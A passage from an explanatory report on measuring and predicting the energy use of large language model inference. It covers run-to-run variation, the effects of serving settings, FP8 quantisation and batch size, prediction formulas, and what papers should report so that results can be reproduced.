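| Chat: 928 input, 282 output tokens | 0.62 Wh | 0.10 Wh | 0.37 Wh |
| Coding agent: 84,600 input, 400 output tokens | 30.2 Wh | 1.15 Wh | 4.28 Wh |

For the frontier model, the gap widens from a factor of 1.7 to 7. In the agent's request, about 77,000 of the input tokens were already in the cache. Bistline and colleagues' defaults count these tokens at the full energy rate for new text, while Llopis-Garcia uses a sixth of that rate. The lower rate is more realistic in principle, because the server doesn't process cached text again, but Llopis-Garcia did not test the estimates against metered energy.

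## Do the measurements repeat in other settings?

Repeated runs on one machine usually agree to within a few per cent. Another laboratory with the same model and GPU can get a figure tens of per cent higher or lower, because settings in the serving software affect energy use. Even a result that other laboratories can reproduce may not hold under other conditions. For example, 8-bit weights save energy on a busy server but can use more on a quiet one.

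### Repeated runs on one machine

*Attention to Detail* (Zine, Coignion and colleagues, 2026), a study of three vLLM settings, has the largest set of repeats. The team tested 12 combinations of the settings with five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on five kinds of task, and ran every case 30 times, for 9,000 runs in total. They used four identical servers with A100 GPUs and ran the cases in random order so that a warm day or an unusual machine would not favour one setting.

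Energy varied by 4.3% between runs of the same case (standard deviation divided by the mean), and idle energy varied by 2.4%. Results this stable require a warm-up. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) ran six warm-up iterations before measuring, so that energy would settle to within 3% over three consecutive runs.

The spread limits how small a difference a study can detect. With a spread of 4.3%, 30 runs of each of two settings can reveal a difference of about 2%. Three runs of each could reliably reveal only a difference of about 10% or more. Many studies use three runs. *Smart but Costly?* (2025), a benchmark of accuracy and energy, is one example.

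A more controlled test needs fewer runs. In *TokenPowerSandbox*, Niu (2026) made a model on one H100 write exactly 128 tokens per request, and energy typically varied by only 0.78% between repeats. Five pairs of runs were enough to show that one configuration used 1.39% less energy than another (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.59%). Niu used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, for both runs in a pair and alternated which configuration ran first.

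### Why a small spread can hide a large error

Repeating a run reduces random error but not systematic error. A GPU sensor that reads 5% low will report about 95 J for every 100 J used in all 30 runs. Zine and colleagues describe their energy values as estimates because they polled the GPU's power only once a second and the A100's sensor measures only a quarter of the running time.

If one card's sensor reads higher than another's, random assignment across the four servers makes the difference add spread to the results instead of favoring one configuration. An error common to all A100s would still affect every result.

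A flawed procedure can also give consistent results. With prefix caching, for example, every repeat of a prompt can give the same falsely low figure. Zine and colleagues cleared the cache between sets of prompts to prevent this, and Niu turned prefix caching off.

### Random sampling and answer length

Differences in answer length probably explain much of the gap between Niu's 0.78% and Zine and colleagues' 4.3%, although the GPUs and instruments also differed. Zine and colleagues let the models end their answers at any length up to 2,048 tokens. The 7% variation in Yang and Armour's benchmarks fits this explanation, since some of their answers could reach 32,000 tokens.

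Servers usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A different choice early in an answer can lead to a different line of reasoning and add hundreds of tokens. Using many prompts averages out some of this variation. If the energy of each answer varies independently by 40% from run to run, the total for 100 similar prompts varies by only 4%.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, removes the random choice but does not guarantee the same answer on another machine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Changing the setting changed a response's length by up to 9,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues measured 0.312 J per token for Qwen 3 32B. At that rate, 9,000 tokens would take about 2,800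 J, which is more energy than the model used for its average science answer.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs and batch sizes lead the software to add numbers in different orders. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

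Calculating at 32-bit precision made answer lengths much more consistent, but it uses more memory and energy than the 16-bit formats common in serving, so it would change the energy use being measured. Researchers can instead fix the output length, as Niu did. This gives a precise figure for energy per token but doesn't measure how much a model tends to write. To measure energy per answer, researchers have to let the model stop by itself, and they have to report the token counts.

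### The same model with different software settings

Zine and colleagues varied prefix caching, chunked prefill and the software that calculates attention. The three attention programs, FlashAttention-2, FlashAttention-3 and FlashInfer, perform the same mathematical operation but organise the arithmetic and memory traffic differently. The table shows how often each setting had a statistically significant effect. The team tested 25 combinations of model and task and could score the answers for ten of them.

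| Setting | Energy | Response time | Time to first token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention software | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 6 of 10 |
| Prefix caching | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 6 of 10 |
| Chunked prefill | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 1 of 10 |

For the same model and task, median energy differed by up to 38.8% between configurations, about nine times the spread of repeated runs. Response time differed by up to 80.6%, and time to first token by up to 324%. Two laboratories could therefore both describe their setup as "Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM on an A100", measure it correctly, and publish quite different figures.

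FlashInfer usually consumed the least energy, while FlashAttention-3 was often the fastest. In conversations with Llama-3.2-3B, FlashInfer used 12% less energy than FlashAttention-3 but took 3% longer. This ranking may not hold on newer hardware, because FlashAttention-3 is tuned for the H100.

Prefix caching lowered energy in 113 of 150 comparisons, but some results are hard to explain. It increased the energy Llama-3.2-3B used in coding sessions. It also clearly reduced the energy Qwen3-32B used to answer questions about long documents, although those prompts shared no opening text the server could reuse. Zine and colleagues suggest that turning on prefix caching changes how vLLM arranges the cache in memory, but they have not tested this.

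Chunked prefill had little effect because most prompts were too short to trigger it. The team reports that vLLM's default settings split a prompt only if it exceeds 8,192 tokens, and that only the long-document task had prompts that long. The result is therefore weak evidence about servers that split prompts into smaller pieces.

These settings also changed accuracy, which is more surprising because none of them is supposed to change the answers. Qwen3-4B scored 0.37 to 0.43 on the long-document questions with FlashInfer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 with the two versions of FlashAttention. Prefix caching lowered the programming scores of two models and raised those of three others.

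Zine and colleagues do not establish whether these shifts come from noise or from rounding. Thirty repetitions should average out most of the randomness in individual answers, so the FlashInfer result probably does not come from random sampling alone. But the test had only 30 questions, too few to show that the advantage would appear on other questions. The mixed effects of prefix caching look more like small disturbances to the calculation than a general change in quality.

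The choice of model still affected energy use more than the settings did. On the programming problems, the lowest-energy configurations used 11.0 kJ with Llama-3.2-3B, 16.2 kJ with Qwen3-4B and 52.3 kJ with Qwen3-32B. Switching Qwen3-32B from FlashAttention-3 to FlashInfer reduced energy use by only about 3%. Large differences between models are therefore likely to remain when the settings change, much as model rankings barely changed between GPUs in Yang and Armour's tests.

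The paper also omits a detail that another laboratory would need. The team selected models that would fit on one GPU, and each of their GPUs had 40 GB of memory. The weights of Qwen3-32B take about 64 GB at 16 bits, and the paper doesn't explain whether the team compressed them or used several GPUs. Others can check the code and data, which the team has published.

### When 8-bit weights save energy

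FP8 is a number format that uses one byte for each value instead of the usual two. Chung and colleagues found that it often increased energy use, while Yang and Armour found savings in 27 of 28 pairs. Batch size explains most of the apparent conflict. Chung and colleagues compared FP8 with 16-bit weights at equal batch sizes:

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy | Range | FP8 was faster | Median change in inter-token latency |
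|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13 to +56% | 1 of 7 | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12 to +32% | 11 of 13 | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29 to 0% | 11 of 12 | −11% |

The loss at small batch sizes is unexpected because decode then spends most of its time fetching weights, and FP8 halves their size. Chung and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the extra operations needed to convert the token data to FP8 before each multiplication and rescale the results afterwards. A small batch also leaves more of the GPU's FP8 arithmetic capacity idle while the chip keeps drawing static power. Merging the extra operations into the multiplication could reduce the loss, so later versions of the software may give different results.

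FP8 can use more or less energy than 16-bit weights depending on the batch size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a decode step uses 5 J plus 0.08 J per request with 16-bit weights, and 6 J plus 0.05 J per request with FP8. FP8 then uses 13% more energy at a batch size of 8, the same amount at about 33, and 26% less at 256.

Yang and Armour compared the two formats only on saturated servers. Their software accepted up to 256 requests at once on the RTX 5090 and up to 1,024 on the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100s. Memory often kept the actual batches below these limits, but most were probably well above 16. Their results are therefore most comparable to the last row of the table, where FP8 nearly always saves energy.

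Their average saving of 27% is still much larger than the 11% in that row. Part of the difference probably comes from memory. Chung and colleagues held the batch size equal, but on a saturated server, smaller weights leave room for more KV caches and therefore larger batches. The 16-bit weights of Qwen3.6-27B take 51.8 GiB, and the FP8 weights take 28.8 GiB. On the RTX PRO 6000, where vLLM could use about 91 GiB, switching to FP8 increases the space for caches from roughly 39 to 62 GiB, or by nearly 60%.

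The savings on different cards fit this explanation. FP8 saved 31% on the RTX PRO 6000 but only 16% on the RTX 5090, where most of the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters. The weights of these models took up little of the card's memory, so halving their size added only about a tenth to the space for caches. The cards and models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that memory is the cause.

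Two other results follow a similar pattern. Niu and colleagues found that FP8 cut energy per token by roughly 30% for Llama 3 405B under three kinds of load. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) compared 16-bit weights with INT8, an 8-bit integer format, on small accelerators meant for use outside data centres. With Llama 3 8B, INT8 typically drew 39% less power but used about 30% more energy because it took longer. The difference in energy nearly disappeared at larger batch sizes.

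Software can also override the effect of batch size. For Qwen 3 Coder 480B, a limitation in vLLM forced the FP8 version to assign the attention work for each request to a single GPU, while the 16-bit version could split that work among several. GPUs with short requests had to wait for GPUs with long ones, and the FP8 version used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size.

The label "FP8" can refer to two different calculations. On Yang and Armour's RTX A6000 cards, vLLM stored the weights in 8 bits but multiplied them at 16-bit precision. On their newer cards, it used native FP8 arithmetic.

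### Predicting energy in a new setting

Formulas can predict energy without measuring every case, but their accuracy depends on how far the new case is from the data used to fit them. Sikand, Mehra and colleagues (*Breaking the ICE*, 2025) estimated energy from little more than a model's parameter count and the lengths of the prompt and answer. They fitted a formula for response time to published benchmark results for A100 GPUs, then multiplied the predicted time by the number of GPUs and an assumed average power.

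Sikand and colleagues checked the method against results from another benchmark, Hugging Face's LLM-Perf Leaderboard. The average error was 15.3% for energy and 22.9% for response time. This is a useful test on outside data, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. All the requests ran one at a time, and the team excluded models with optimisations such as compressed weights, leaving 46 of more than 500 results. The team warns that its assumption of single requests may not hold for commercial services.

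Some of the published values appear to have the wrong unit. In one example, an answer takes 3.75 seconds and 3.99 J, which implies an average power of about 1 W, but an idle A100 draws about 77 W. If the measured and predicted values have the same mistake, the percentage errors are unaffected, but the joule figures would still be unsafe to reuse.

Niu tested whether a simple formula, adjusted using measurements of one model on one H100, could predict the energy use of workloads with other prompt lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests. Niu recorded the predictions before measuring these workloads, so the results could not influence them. The average error was 6.2% on eight new workloads and 7.4% on nine more. Without the adjustment, the error on the first eight was 63%, so most of the accuracy came from measurements on the same GPU.

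When Niu changed the serving settings instead, the adjustment no longer applied, and the unadjusted formula had an average error of 19.5%. It still ranked 12 configurations by energy fairly well. But it almost reversed their order for time to first token, so someone relying on it could have chosen one of the slowest configurations to respond.

An energy prediction can also be accurate when the estimates behind it are wrong, because an overestimate of power can offset an underestimate of time. With one request at a time, the adjusted formula predicted energy to within 10% on average, but its error for time to first token was 79%.

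Other predictors have errors in a similar range. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested its formula on models left out of the fitting data. *TokenJoule* (2026) used outside measurements to test a method that needs no measurements of the target GPU.

| Predictor | What was new in the test | Average energy error |
|---|---|---|
| Niu, adjusted formula | Prompt length and number of requests | 6.2% and 7.4% |
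| *TokenJoule* | Measurements from an outside source | 9.5% |
| Sikand and colleagues | Models from another benchmark, one request at a time | 15.3% |
| *PIE-P* | A model left out of the fitting data | 15.8–24.5% |
| Niu, unadjusted formula | Serving settings | 19.5% |

These errors come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also averages, and an unfamiliar load can produce much larger errors. Aun and colleagues' formula, for example, underestimated energy by up to 70.5% because it assumed the wrong batch size. Evidence about unfamiliar GPUs was especially scarce until recently. *WattGPU* (2026), which proposes a predictor for them, notes that earlier methods required measurements of the target model running on the target GPU.

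A short measurement is often a better choice for anyone with access to the hardware. In Niu's study, test runs of 64 requests predicted the energy of the full 256-request workload to within 1.2% on average. Three such runs for each of the 12 configurations took 12 minutes of GPU time in total.

### What published studies report

Many papers leave out information that another laboratory would need to repeat the measurements. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies of ways to save energy, chosen from 5,047 search results. Sixty-three of the 123 studies did not name the tool behind their energy figures. NVIDIA's NVML library was the most common named tool, used in 28 studies, while only seven studies used Intel's RAPL counters and only six used an external power meter.

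The review also counted what the studies measured. Twenty-four reported energy per token and 18 reported energy per request. Twenty-one reported carbon figures, but only five considered broader measures such as PUE or water use. Only six included long prompts in their test data.

These counts describe research on saving energy better than research on measuring it. Masthan Ali and colleagues excluded studies that only compared or benchmarked models, although such studies are the most likely to explain their instruments. They also included designs for new chips, so some of the 63 studies without a named tool probably estimated power by simulation.

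Two of the review's statements also need correcting. It says that 117 studies relied only on software monitoring, but that figure counts every study except the six with external meters, so it includes studies that named no tool. In one table, a system that batches requests achieves 18 to 22 times the throughput of its comparison, but a later passage misreports this improvement as an increase in latency.

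### What a paper needs to state

*Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) provides an example of thorough record-keeping. For every measurement, the test software saved the serving configuration, the exact model and tokenizer versions, the driver version, the GPU clock speeds and an identifier for the software container. It also stored digital fingerprints of the raw logs so that others can detect any later change.

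Fingerprints help only if the files still exist. Niu's study also used fingerprints, but the detailed power logs from the comparison of configurations are no longer available, so readers can only recalculate its results from summaries.

For another laboratory to reproduce an energy result, a paper should state:

- the exact model and tokenizer versions, and the number formats used for storage and arithmetic
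- the type and number of GPUs, their power limit, the driver version and how the software divided the model among them
- the serving software and its version, with the attention program, prefix caching, chunked prefill and batch limits
- the prompts or their lengths, the pattern in which requests arrived and the batch size that the server actually reached
- the sampling settings, reasoning mode and output limit, with the number of tokens generated and the share of answers cut off
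- the instrument, the equipment it covered, the warm-up, the start and end of the measurement, and the treatment of idle power
- the number of repeats and their spread, with total energy, the number of requests, response times and any accuracy score
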